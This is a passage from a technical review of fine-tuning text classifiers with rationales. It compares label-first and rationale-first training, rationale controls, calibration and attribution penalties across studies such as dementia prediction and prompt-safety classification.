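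Why would a model's rationales be right less often than its direct predictions? One reason is that a long rationale takes up most of the training loss, which leaves little for the few words that commit it to a label. Another is chance, which affects even a perfectly trained model. Suppose the likelier of two outcomes has an 80% chance given everything in the input. A label-only model always picks that outcome and is right 80% of the time. A rationale-first model that has learned the training distribution exactly will argue for the likelier outcome in 80% of its rationales and for the other in 20%. If it generates one rationale at random and follows it, its accuracy is

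0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Taking a vote over many rationales recovers most of the loss, and choosing the most probable word at each step usually helps too. The loss disappears when the input determines the label, so it should be small for plainly inoffensive posts and large for predictions about someone's future health.

How much the mismatch matters depends on how closely the label follows the rationale, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured the probability a model gave its eventual answer to a medical question before it wrote any reasoning. Training on rationales lowered this probability from 0.75 to 0.64, so the answer came to depend more on what the model wrote. But *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that in content-safety models that reason first, the verdict is fixed before the reasoning begins. In such a model,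 the quality of the rationale would make little difference to the verdict.

### Dementia prediction

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of the loss in performance. Its models predicted whether a person would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data covered 42,566 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, of whom 8,802 later developed dementia and the rest were matched controls. Each record lists the person's sex and their earlier diagnoses, test results and habits, with the age at each. An average record contains only 17.7 of the 1,167 possible entries, and no single entry decides the outcome.

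Su and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each training record with its correct label and asked it to write a justification, either as one paragraph or as three short steps. They told it not to state the label or invent evidence. They then fine-tuned two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, combining three target formats (labels only and the two kinds of rationale) with three training set sizes, four learning rates, two base models and seven ways of generating text. They tested all 504 configurations on the same 853 people.

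Mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for label-only training, 0.604 with paragraphs before the label and 0.592 with steps before it. The best configurations scored 0.849, 0.698 and 0.693 respectively. Even the best rationale-first configuration scored below the label-only median of 0.755, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the configurations come from only 72 trained models, each run in seven ways, so the reported p-values (as low as 10⁻⁵⁷) overstate the certainty.

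More data widened the gap. As the training set grew from 1,533 to 15,323 examples, the label-only average rose from 0.707 to 0.771. The average for paragraphs rose by 0.030, and the average for steps rose by about 0.005, a gain not distinguishable from zero. Using a base model built for reasoning didn't narrow the gap either. Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when trained on labels only (0.750 versus 0.719) but lower when trained to write paragraphs first (0.587 versus 0.620).

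The researchers then moved the label in front of the same paragraphs. The table shows ROC-AUC followed by average precision.

| Base model | Label-only | Rationale-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 / 0.473 | 0.738 / 0.390 | 0.814 / 0.567 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 / 0.516 | 0.676 / 0.404 | 0.788 / 0.505 |

Label-first training recovered all the performance that rationale-first training had lost. It is less clear whether label-first training is better than training on labels alone, because its ROC-AUC is only slightly higher and its average precision on Qwen3-8B is slightly lower. The result does show that these rationales are not harmful regardless of position.

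Part of the gap in ROC-AUC probably comes from the models' scores rather than the labels they chose. The researchers based each score on how strongly the model favored "1" over "0" when it wrote the label. After a rationale supporting one answer, that score is likely to be extreme, so it does little to show which of two flagged patients is at higher risk. The label-only results suggest that scoring can affect ROC-AUC substantially. Those models averaged about 0.768 when the most probable word was chosen at each step, but 0.615 under one sampling setting, perhaps because that setting discarded the less likely label before the score was computed. Average F1, which depends only on the chosen labels, differed much less between formats: 0.332 for label-only training, 0.284 for paragraphs and 0.291 for steps.

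However, the chosen labels got worse. The best paragraph configuration wrongly flagged 86 controls and missed 112 future patients, while the best label-only configuration wrongly flagged 26 and missed 98. The paragraph configuration often predicted dementia from common risk factors alone, such as smoking or a high body mass index. In other cases, it predicted no dementia despite a real combination of risks, because the record contained no explicit dementia diagnosis.

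These mistakes also fit a second explanation from Su and colleagues, besides the mismatch, that a justification can be medically correct and still fail to separate the two groups, because many future patients and many controls have high blood pressure. A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales for logic, medical correctness, relevance and fidelity to the record, and the average scores were between 7.00 and 8.67 (apparently out of 10). Poor medical quality is therefore an unlikely cause, but the ratings don't measure how well a rationale distinguishes future patients from controls.

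A few-shot test, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, gives less direct evidence on that question. Without examples, the base models had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.552, or 0.563 when the prompt asked for reasoning. Five examples with rationales raised it to 0.648. The researchers conclude that the rationales carry useful information. That may be right, but they report no test of five examples with labels alone, so the examples could have helped by showing what high-risk and low-risk records look like.

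A final test of the same comparison, on heart disease and stroke, used Qwen3-8B, 1,533 training records and one random seed. ROC-AUC was 0.669 for label-only training and 0.632 for rationale-first training. At the default threshold, however, the rationale-first model did better, because it detected 12.3% of the people who later became patients and the label-only model detected only 2.9%. A lower threshold would probably have suited the label-only model better.

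These results don't measure robustness to shift, because the test patients came from the same population as the training patients, and the researchers trained new models for heart disease instead of applying the dementia models to it. The study shows that rationale-first training can reduce performance on in-distribution data. A classifier trained this way could still lose less performance than a label-only one when the data change.

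### Rationales written with the answer in view

The dementia experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of showing GPT-5.4 the answer, because GPT-5.4 was shown the label for every rationale it wrote. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of showing the answer in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with a prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked the model to reach it. They kept only solutions with the right answer and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of solutions.

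On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before fine-tuning, while the other copy scored 78.9%. Cutting the unaided solutions down to the same length as the others still gave 95.0%, so length didn't cause the gap. What the prompt asked for mattered more than whether it showed the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but asked the model to derive the result first, the score was 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it was around 94%.

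Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the answer early. A copy of the model trained only on these solutions scored 64.2%. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of a typical solution, raised the score to 88.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to generate reasoning toward an answer it already had, which is useless on a new problem.

The dementia study used the harmful kind of instruction, asking GPT-5.4 to explain why the given label was correct. But the maths result may not carry over to classification. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model selects an option as a classifier does. Their models had trained on maths solutions, though, not on rationales for multiple-choice answers, so this finding isn't decisive either. A direct test would compare classifiers trained on rationales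 from a model that was given the labels with classifiers trained on rationales from a model that had to predict them.

### Order on other classification tasks

Shi and colleagues found a similar result to the dementia study when they compared the two orders on Chinese-language tasks such as stance detection and topic classification, using Qwen1.5 models from 2024. They also tested their mixed models, which learn labels and rationales in separate examples, with and without having them write a rationale first. The table gives average scores over five in-distribution tasks.

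| Parameters | Label-only | Label-first | Rationale-first | Mixed, answering directly | Mixed, writing a rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 68.1 | 61.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

The last two columns come from the same weights, so the difference between them shows how much performance drops when the model writes a rationale before the label at test time. The drop shrinks from 6.3 points in the smallest model to 1.1 in the largest. The researchers examined cases that a 7-billion-parameter model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it wrote a rationale first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text rather than faulty logic. A rationale covers more of the input than the label requires, which gives a weak model more chances to misunderstand something.

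Here label-first training was also worse than label-only training, unlike in the dementia study. The label's share of the loss seems to explain this. When the researchers averaged the label and rationale losses separately, the three model sizes scored 77.0, 88.8 and 91.8 answering directly, all higher than with label-only training. Even with this change, writing the rationale first lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 3.7 points.

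In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two image-and-text models to give the same rationales either before or after the label. The main task was to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Giving the label first produced a higher F1 than giving the rationale first for every label in both models, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. Results were mixed on two other tasks, one that requires outside knowledge and one that involves matching captions to very similar images. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), models fine-tuned to explain before classifying hateful memes also did worse on nearly every measure than models trained to classify directly.

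The disadvantage of writing the rationale first seems to arise largely in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, one of Liang and colleagues' models had an F1 of 79.2% on contradictions when it wrote the rationale first and 52.1% when it answered first. After fine-tuning, the scores were 87.4% and 88.4%. Shi and colleagues' 7- and 32-billion-parameter models also did slightly better with a rationale before fine-tuning. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested three models on fact-checking without task-specific training. Order changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points, and two of the three models did better with the rationale first. Fine-tuning appears to improve direct answers much more than it improves the rationales.

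Alderete and colleagues note that, in a 2024 comparison by Wadhwa and colleagues, training with the label before the rationale worked better than the reverse order on every model and dataset tested.

### What label-first training can and cannot do

When the rationale comes after the label, it can influence the label only by changing the model's weights during training. This can still help, because the rationale's loss adjusts the layers that build the internal representation of the post, and the model also uses those layers to compute the label.

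Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, tested an extreme version. They trained ten open models only on justifications that followed the answer, with no loss on the answer itself. In 73% of comparisons, the trained models answered more accurately than the same models with only an instruction to answer first and then justify the answer. Text that comes after an answer can therefore improve the computation that produces it. (A developer can also stop the model after the label, which makes it about as fast as a label-only classifier.)

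*Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* suggests another benefit of putting the label first, which is that the rationale acts as an "error amplifier". If the model would have misjudged a post, it is likely to predict an argument for the wrong label. The correct rationale then produces a high loss, so training concentrates on the examples that are hard for the model.

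A model trained to give the label first can't work out its answer in written steps. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers and must compute the label by the end of one pass. If the rationale comes first, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. The difference is large in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, none of Sin and colleagues' ten open models exceeded 48% when prompted to answer first. The copy of Qwen3-8B that Lee and colleagues trained on unaided solutions reasoned before answering and scored 95.4%. A classifier might need written steps to apply a moderation policy with several nested exceptions, but it doesn't need them to recognise a film title in a post.

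The order also affects how useful the rationale is as an explanation. *SCOTT* (2023) uses rationale-first training because a rationale written after the label can't have influenced the decision. Label-first training also has a mismatch, described in *Reason2Decide* (2025). The model learns to explain correct labels, but at test time it has to explain its own predictions, some of which are wrong. This can produce a bad explanation, but it doesn't change the label.

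### Order on shifted data

Rationale-first training can be more accurate on shifted data despite the mismatch. If the model always gives the label its rationale supports, it beats direct training whenever the share of rationales that support the correct label is higher than direct accuracy on the same data. For example, direct accuracy might fall from 80% to 55% because usernames no longer predict offensiveness, while the share of correct rationales falls only from 70% to 66%. Rationale-first training would then be 10 points less accurate on in-distribution data and 11 points more accurate on shifted data. If the test posts are instead full of unfamiliar slang, the rationales could lose more accuracy than the direct answers. Ludan and colleagues' rationale-first results on e-SNLI fit the first case, with a small loss when there was no planted cue and a large gain when there was one.

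Alderete and colleagues provide the most useful recent evidence on how label-first training performs on shifted data. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with and without a one-sentence reason after the label. They tested it on three collections from other sources: WildJailbreak (synthetic prompts, half of them adversarially rewritten), ToxicChat (prompts from real users) and OR-Bench (mostly harmless prompts that look harmful). The first three rows of the table give balanced accuracy, and the last two give the share of prompts flagged. Each cell lists the label-only result first.

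| Test | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 78.7% → 82.7% | 81.3% → 82.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 55.7% → 69.0% | 57.7% → 68.7% |
| ToxicChat | 76.8% → 84.5% | 77.8% → 86.3% |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged | 66.0% → 29.1% | 45.7% → 34.2% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts flagged | 81.8% → 88.4% | 73.9% → 93.0% |

The rationales helped much more on shifted data than on in-distribution data. With full fine-tuning, the in-distribution gain of 1.3 points was within the noise, but the gain on WildJailbreak was 11 points. The share of harmless prompts flagged also fell from 45.7% to 34.2%, though the size of this drop is uncertain because the measure varied greatly between random seeds. The models caught more toxic prompts as well, so they hadn't simply become more lenient. The untuned learning rate may have inflated the LoRA gains, but it probably doesn't explain all of the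 13-point gain on WildJailbreak, since lowering it improved the label-only model by less than 2 points on in-distribution data.

This experiment had no rationale-first model, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two orders on shifted data after training on the same rationales. The two orders may well respond differently to a false cue. In label-first training, a username that perfectly predicts the label can still bring the label's loss close to zero, and the model can use what it learned about insults only to write the rationale that follows. In rationale-first training, the label depends on a rationale that the username alone can't fully predict. This may partly explain why rationales reduced shortcut learning more clearly in Ludan and colleagues' rationale-first experiments than in Ross and colleagues' label-first ones, although the two studies also used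 different models and kinds of cue.

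## What the rationale has to contain

A rationale may make a classifier more accurate through something other than the reasons it gives. It also lengthens the training target, adds words associated with the label, and gives the model something to fit besides the labels. If one of these effects produced the gain, developers could replace rationales with text that is much cheaper to produce.

### Five explanations and their controls

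Researchers can separate the explanations by replacing the rationales with text that has only some of their properties and then retraining the model.

| Possible source of the gain | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Reasons that fit the particular post | Give each post a rationale written for another post with the same label. If the reasons matter, the gain shrinks. |
| Words related to the label | Replace the rationale with words close in meaning to the label, such as "insulting" and "rude" for "Offensive". If these are enough, the gain remains. |
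| Agreement with the label | Compare rationales swapped only between posts with the same label with rationales swapped between any posts. |
| Extra length | Add the same sentence to every label. If length is enough, the gain remains. |
| Less overfitting | Swap rationales between any posts. The text is still varied and hard to predict, but it says nothing about the post or its label. |

The last explanation is that the rationale is a useful distraction. Text that the model can't easily predict keeps adding to the loss, which might stop the model from fitting its training labels too closely.

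These controls are easier to interpret when the label comes first. In rationale-first training, the model has to write the replacement text before the label, so bad text can make the label less accurate as well as remove the benefit of the original rationale. If it does both, the control exaggerates how much the original content contributed to the gain.

### Scrambled text and key words

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) tested several of these explanations on three small, now old models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B). The tasks were three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale is that bodybuilders typically have more strength. A larger model, given the correct answers, wrote the rationales.

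The table gives accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, calculated from the separate results. Label-only training averaged 64.9%.

| Text added to the label | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Full rationale, words scrambled | 32.7% | 72.0% |
| 15 key words from the rationale | not tested | 74.2% |
| The same key words, scrambled | not tested | 73.8% |
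| 15 words closest in meaning to the label | not tested | 64.8% |

When placed after the label, scrambled rationales kept about 7 of the 8 points that intact ones gained, so a rationale in this position doesn't have to be coherent to help. It doesn't need most of its words either, since some gain remained until Wadhwa and colleagues had hidden more than 60% of its tokens at random.

To find the key words, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model to write rationales before labels and estimated how strongly each rationale token influenced the label. They kept the 15 most influential tokens out of an average of 36, such as "more", "strength" and "faster" in the baseball example. For one dataset, they also paid people to pick out the words needed to answer each question. The words people chose raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 7.9 for the automatically chosen words and 7.1 for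 the full rationale, so people weren't especially good at judging which words would help a model.

Adding words close in meaning to the label did not help, probably because a model that has just written the label can predict them without using the question. These targets also had many extra words, so the result is evidence against length as the reason rationales help. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested length by putting identical, meaningless tokens before the label. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of them, perhaps because they gave it extra computation before it answered, but it never did as well as with rationales.

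The very low score for scrambled rationales placed before the label mostly shows that bad targets can break a model's output. On one dataset with only two answers per question, the three models scored between 21% and 45%, which is worse than guessing, probably because many outputs contained no valid answer. Similarly, when the researchers hid most of the tokens in a rationale placed before the label, the models often wrote placeholder tokens until they reached the length limit.

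Scrambling also leaves much of the content in place. "Strength", "bodybuilders" and "faster" still indicate which facts bear on the question, in any order. So the experiment shows that rationales placed after the label don't need grammar or argument, but it doesn't show that they don't need content. It used only ordinary test sets. Its accuracies also have no error bars, so the one-point lead of key words over full rationales is weak evidence that key words work better.

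### Rationales borrowed from other examples

Alderete and colleagues tested content, agreement and length separately, using their classifier of unsafe prompts. Under LoRA, adding a one-sentence reason after the label had raised balanced accuracy by 4.00 points. To confirm that the reasons were specific enough for a swap to matter, they checked 50 at random and found none that could have served for another prompt with the same label. They then retrained the model with three substitutes for the reasons. The last column shows how often each version flagged prompts in OR-Bench, the shifted test set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

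| Text after the label | Balanced accuracy, in-distribution | Share of the gain kept | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 0% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | none | 58.1% |
| A reason from any other prompt | 80.3% | 42% | 44.3% |
| A reason from another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% | 29.1% |

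The repeated sentence was as long as an average reason but brought no gain in accuracy, so length alone doesn't help. The model learned this sentence within a few hundred training steps, and the sentence then added almost nothing to the loss. The borrowed reasons stayed unpredictable and kept the loss high until the end of training. Varied text therefore seems to help a little even when it is unrelated to the prompt.

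There is only weak evidence that the rationale has to agree with the label. Borrowing rationales from examples with the same label, rather than from examples with any label, improved performance by about 0.8 points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6, estimated from the spread between training runs.

Unrelated text may have helped only by compensating for a learning rate that was too high. At half the learning rate, the label-only model reached 80.4%, level with the model trained on reasons from any other prompt. The model trained on each prompt's own reason still beat this label-only model by 2.33 points (90% interval 1.15 to 3.52), so content specific to the prompt is the best-supported source of the gain.

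Reduced overfitting also explains the timing of the gain poorly. Training made only one pass through the data, so the model had little chance to memorize examples through repetition. If reasons mainly prevented overfitting, they should have helped most when the model had seen few examples. Instead, the gain grew from 2.2 points after 4,000 examples to 4.0 points after all 29,095.

Adding reasons improved LoRA by 2.73 points more than it improved full fine-tuning (95% interval 0.88 to 4.59), which removed full fine-tuning's earlier lead. The researchers had predicted that a longer target would instead widen LoRA's deficit. They suggest that LoRA may depend more on the continuing loss from varied text. They didn't train the fully fine-tuned model on the substitutes, so it isn't clear whether its smaller gain has the same sources as LoRA's.

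### Controls on shifted data

The strongest evidence on shifted data comes from Ludan and colleagues. Fine-tuning with rationales had made their largest GPT-3 model rely much less on planted cues. They then swapped rationales between examples with the same label on CREAK and e-SNLI, the two tasks where rationales had helped most.

Averaged over three cues and both tasks, valid rationales raised accuracy by 10.25 points over label-only training, and swapped rationales raised it by 2.85 points. Content specific to the example therefore accounts for up to about 70% of the gain from valid rationales. The share may be smaller, because learning to write irrelevant rationales before the label could itself have lowered accuracy.

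The 2.85-point average gain is also uncertain. Swapped rationales raised accuracy by 0.8 to 7.2 points in five of the six combinations of task and cue, and lowered it by 5.6 points in the sixth (e-SNLI with the present-tense cue). For that sixth combination, the paper reports label-only accuracy of 85.8% in this test but 76.0% in its main results. With the 76.0% figure, the average gain from swapped rationales would be 4.5 points.

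If the signs are ignored, prediction-cue correlations with swapped rationales averaged about 0.40 on CREAK and 0.34 on e-SNLI, worse than with valid rationales (0.253 and 0.192) but better than with labels only (0.57 and 0.43). The signed averages for swapped rationales were lower, at 0.116 and 0.134, because the cluster cue's strongly negative correlation on both tasks cancelled out positive correlations for the other cues. That negative sign may be accidental, since the algorithm numbers its two clusters arbitrarily.

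Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant rationales might distract the model enough to make it "forget" the cue, though they didn't test this. Without a planted cue, accuracy with swapped rationales was 86.2% on CREAK and 90.0% on e-SNLI, each about a point higher than with valid rationales.

Ross and colleagues found no such general benefit from irrelevant text. They shuffled the rationales among 1,000 textual inference examples, placing the label before the rationale. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to label-only training for the original rationales, followed by the shuffled ones.

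| Model | Edited examples | Misleading features | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.04 / −5.60 | +1.41 / −4.40 | +0.96 / −0.21 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.80 / −2.45 | +3.61 / 0.00 | +1.42 / +0.96 |
| BART-large | +1.75 / −2.11 | +2.04 / −2.51 | +0.44 / +0.86 |
| T5-large | +0.62 / −0.23 | −0.42 / −2.62 | −1.13 / +3.02 |

Shuffled rationales usually left models less accurate than training on labels alone, which suggests that rationales don't work mainly by reducing overfitting. The exception is HANS, where T5-large improved with shuffled rationales. The gain is about three times its standard error, so it may be real, but the model was still right less than 55% of the time on a test where guessing gets 50%.

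Shuffled text hurt these models but slightly helped the prompt classifier, although both experiments put the label first. One possible reason is that Ross and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, so their label-only models didn't have too high a learning rate, a problem that unrelated text could have offset. With only 1,000 examples, unrelated text may also have interfered more with learning the task.

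Irrelevant text appears more useful in the OR-Bench results. Training with a reason from any other prompt achieved about 59% of the reduction in false alarms achieved with the prompt's own reason, and a reason from another prompt with the same label achieved about 69%. However, false-alarm rates in this study could vary by 13 to 18 points between random seeds. The comparison of substitute reasons also left out toxic prompts, so the models trained on them may have flagged fewer prompts of every kind.

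There is fairly strong evidence that rationales help on shifted data when their content fits the example, and varied but irrelevant text may also help somewhat. The repeated sentence had no clear effect on OR-Bench, because its 8-point reduction was small relative to the variation between seeds. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test scrambled rationales, key words or label-related words on shifted data. A few key words might be enough to improve ordinary accuracy but not to steer a model away from a false cue.

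### Model-written rationales and arguments about wrong answers

A language model can also write useful rationales. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten examples with human-written rationales and had it write rationales for the rest of the training set, given the correct labels. They added each new rationale to the pool of examples for later prompts. The table shows the improvement over label-only training on the data without planted cues.

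| Rationales written by | Accuracy gain, CREAK | Accuracy gain, e-SNLI | Fall in prediction-cue correlation, CREAK | Fall in prediction-cue correlation, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.0 points | 13.1 points | 0.308 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3 | 8.3 points | 10.1 points | 0.347 | 0.223 |

GPT-3 wrote the rationales and was then fine-tuned on them, so the gain didn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge. But it saw the correct label when writing them, which the classifier didn't have at test time. Su and colleagues' dementia models were trained on rationales written in the same way and did badly when they had to write the rationale before the label, so this method can fail on other tasks.

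It also matters whether a rationale supports the right answer or argues against the wrong ones. Ross and colleagues used commonsense questions with three kinds of human-written rationale: why the right answer is right, why the other answers are wrong, and a paragraph combining both. For a question about where to get a dog, the rationale against the wrong answers includes the points that dogs in a park are strays and that a rug is a floor covering.

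With 1,000 training examples, BART-large scored 48.3% when trained on labels alone. Rationales for the right answer raised the score by 2.2 points, while rationales about wrong answers lowered it by 4.1 and the combined paragraphs lowered it by 2.3. On the subset where features correlated with the answer were misleading, the changes were +2.2, −3.7 and −1.7 points. BART-base and T5-large also did worse with rationales about wrong answers, but GPT-2 medium improved slightly with all three kinds.

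The researchers suggest that rationales about wrong answers are less relevant to the correct answer. They tried to rule out length by cutting the longer rationales to 96 tokens, and BART-large still lost accuracy. But rationales about wrong answers averaged 60 tokens, compared with 29 for the right answer, so the limit would have left most of them much longer than those for the right answer, and length could still explain part of the loss.

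*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied rationales that reach the wrong answer. The researchers had a model write long chains of reasoning for maths problems and for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They sorted the chains by whether the final answer matched the reference answer, then fine-tuned five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on only the right-answer chains or only the wrong-answer chains.

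The table gives average accuracy over the five models, with right-answer training first and wrong-answer training second.

| Training questions | Maths tests | General reasoning tests | Planning and medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50.4% → 49.8% | 53.4% → 65.3% | 53.2% → 57.3% |
| MMLU | 44.5% → 46.5% | 64.4% → 62.0% | 57.7% → 59.0% |

Models trained on wrong-answer chains did slightly worse on tests similar to the training questions but better on other subjects. Tian and colleagues point out that a chain with a wrong final answer can still contain many valid steps. They also found that the loss fell more slowly on these chains, and argue that the variety of mistakes prevents overfitting. The overfitting explanation is more plausible here than in the prompt-safety experiment because training made 20 passes through the data.

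But many of the "wrong" answers may have been right. When another model classified the errors, it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 in maths (71%) to the evaluation, meaning that either the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct one. For MMLU the share was 23%, so that experiment is a better test of faulty reasoning. Its transfer gains were much smaller and essentially disappeared for the two largest models. Sorting by the final answer probably also put harder questions in the wrong-answer set, which could affect transfer regardless of the chains' content.

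The finding is a reason to question filters that discard every rationale whose answer doesn't match the label, but it doesn't mean that wrong rationales help a classifier. In a task with two labels, a rationale that reaches the wrong answer teaches the model the opposite label. A model can learn from the many correct steps before the mistake in a long maths solution, but a one-sentence rationale for "Offensive" on the post about the apes contains almost none.

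### Accuracy and calibration across 18 tasks

Length, agreement with the label and reduced overfitting are general properties of rationales, but rationales help on only some tasks, so none of these properties seems to be sufficient. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, on 18 tasks with up to 20,000 examples each. Rationale-first training raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths tasks and also helped on two sets of science questions. It lowered accuracy on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection.

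Performance on some tasks still got worse when the researchers tried prompts by two other people and rationales from two stronger models. A likely explanation is that a maths rationale contains intermediate results that the model needs, while a rationale for the sentiment of a review mostly restates what the model can already detect.

Rationales more often improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence (the winning answer's share of the ten votes) and calculated the expected calibration error:

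ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total number of predictions. A model that gives the same answer all ten times to every question but is right on only 60% of them has an error of 0.40.

Calibration was better with rationales than with labels alone on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average calibration error was 0.506 after label-only training and 0.059 after training with rationales. Before fine-tuning, the model's calibration error was 0.122 when it answered directly, so label-only training made it far more overconfident.

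Improvements in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. The researchers think task difficulty drives both. Some of the correlation may be arithmetic. If a label-only model gives nearly the same answer every time, its calibration error is close to its error rate, so hard tasks leave the most room for improvement on both measures. A model that writes ten different rationales can reach different answers, which lowers its confidence when it is unsure. These were ordinary test sets, so the calibration benefit might not carry over to shifted data.

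The researchers also fitted a line for predicting the effect of rationales from label-only accuracy. As printed, the formula has a plus sign that would predict a gain on every task, which contradicts their results. With the minus sign that their described trend requires, it is

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

with both accuracies written as fractions. Rationales would then help when label-only accuracy is below about 84%, and a classifier that is already 95% accurate would lose about 9 points. The huge gains in maths strongly influence this line, so it probably overestimates how much rationales would help an ordinary text classifier.

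## Rationales given as marked words in the input

When the rationale consists of words that an annotator marked in the post, training pushes the classifier to rely on those words. The classifier doesn't write a rationale at test time, so it avoids the errors that a badly written rationale can cause. However, the marks don't explain how the words lead to the label.

### The explanation penalty

The usual method adds a penalty to the label loss:

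loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − mᵢ|

Here n is the number of words, sᵢ estimates how much the model relied on word i, mᵢ is the target set by the annotator's marks, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Only the training examples need marks.

Suppose an offensive training post reads "@sam pathetic loser", and an annotator marks the last two words. If the targets have to add up to 1, each marked word gets 0.5.

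| | "@sam" | "pathetic" | "loser" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the marks | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Model relying on the username | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Model relying on the insult | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

If both models give "Offensive" a probability of 0.9, they have the same label loss, 0.11, and label-only training does not favour either. With λ = 1, the total losses are 0.57 and 0.17, so training with the penalty favours the model that relies on the insult. This works only if the scores sᵢ measure what the model relies on.

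Developers compute these scores with an attribution method. The simplest method uses the attention weights in the model's top layer, which determine how much information that layer takes from each word. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers. Input-times-gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word by the rate at which the output changes when those numbers change.

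A stricter alternative uses one model to extract words from the post and another to classify the post from those words alone. If the extractor drops "@sam", the classifier can't use it, whereas a penalty only discourages its use. But the extractor still reads the whole post, and its choice of words can reveal the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise in such pipelines even when the dataset is clean. For example, an extractor could select a comma from every offensive post and a full stop from every inoffensive one, and the classifier could get every label right from punctuation alone. Training the extractor on human-marked words makes this less likely.

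### Film reviews and textual inference

Earlier studies had mostly found that marked words did not improve accuracy on in-distribution data. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they help on shifted data. The idea was that a word that happens to be common in positive film reviews still predicts the label in other reviews from the same collection, but not in restaurant reviews.

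They fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA, a model of similar age, on 1,200 film reviews, without the explanation penalty. They used an extraction pipeline and joint training, in which a shared network learns to predict both the label and the words a person would mark. The accuracies below are averages over five seeds.

| Test set | BERT, label-only | BERT, joint | BERT, pipeline | ELECTRA, label-only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, pipeline |
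|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 85.9% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 93.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Edited film reviews | 89.3% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| Film review snippets | 77.6% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 78.1% | 83.5% | 92.3% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Tweets | 70.6% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8% | 85.7% | 91.6% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 94.7% |

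ELECTRA's results fit the prediction well. Marked words didn't improve its in-distribution accuracy, but they raised its average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 3.2 points with joint training and 6.0 points with the pipeline. The prediction fits BERT's results poorly, because its in-distribution accuracy rose by at least 4 points and its average accuracy on the shifted sets rose by less than 3. The pipeline's gains came mainly from Amazon and Yelp, and on tweets it did slightly worse than label-only training.

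Marking rationales in a quarter of the training reviews often worked about as well as marking them in all of the reviews. With joint training, ELECTRA scored 84.5% on Yelp when 25% of the training reviews had marked rationales and 84.6% when all of them did.

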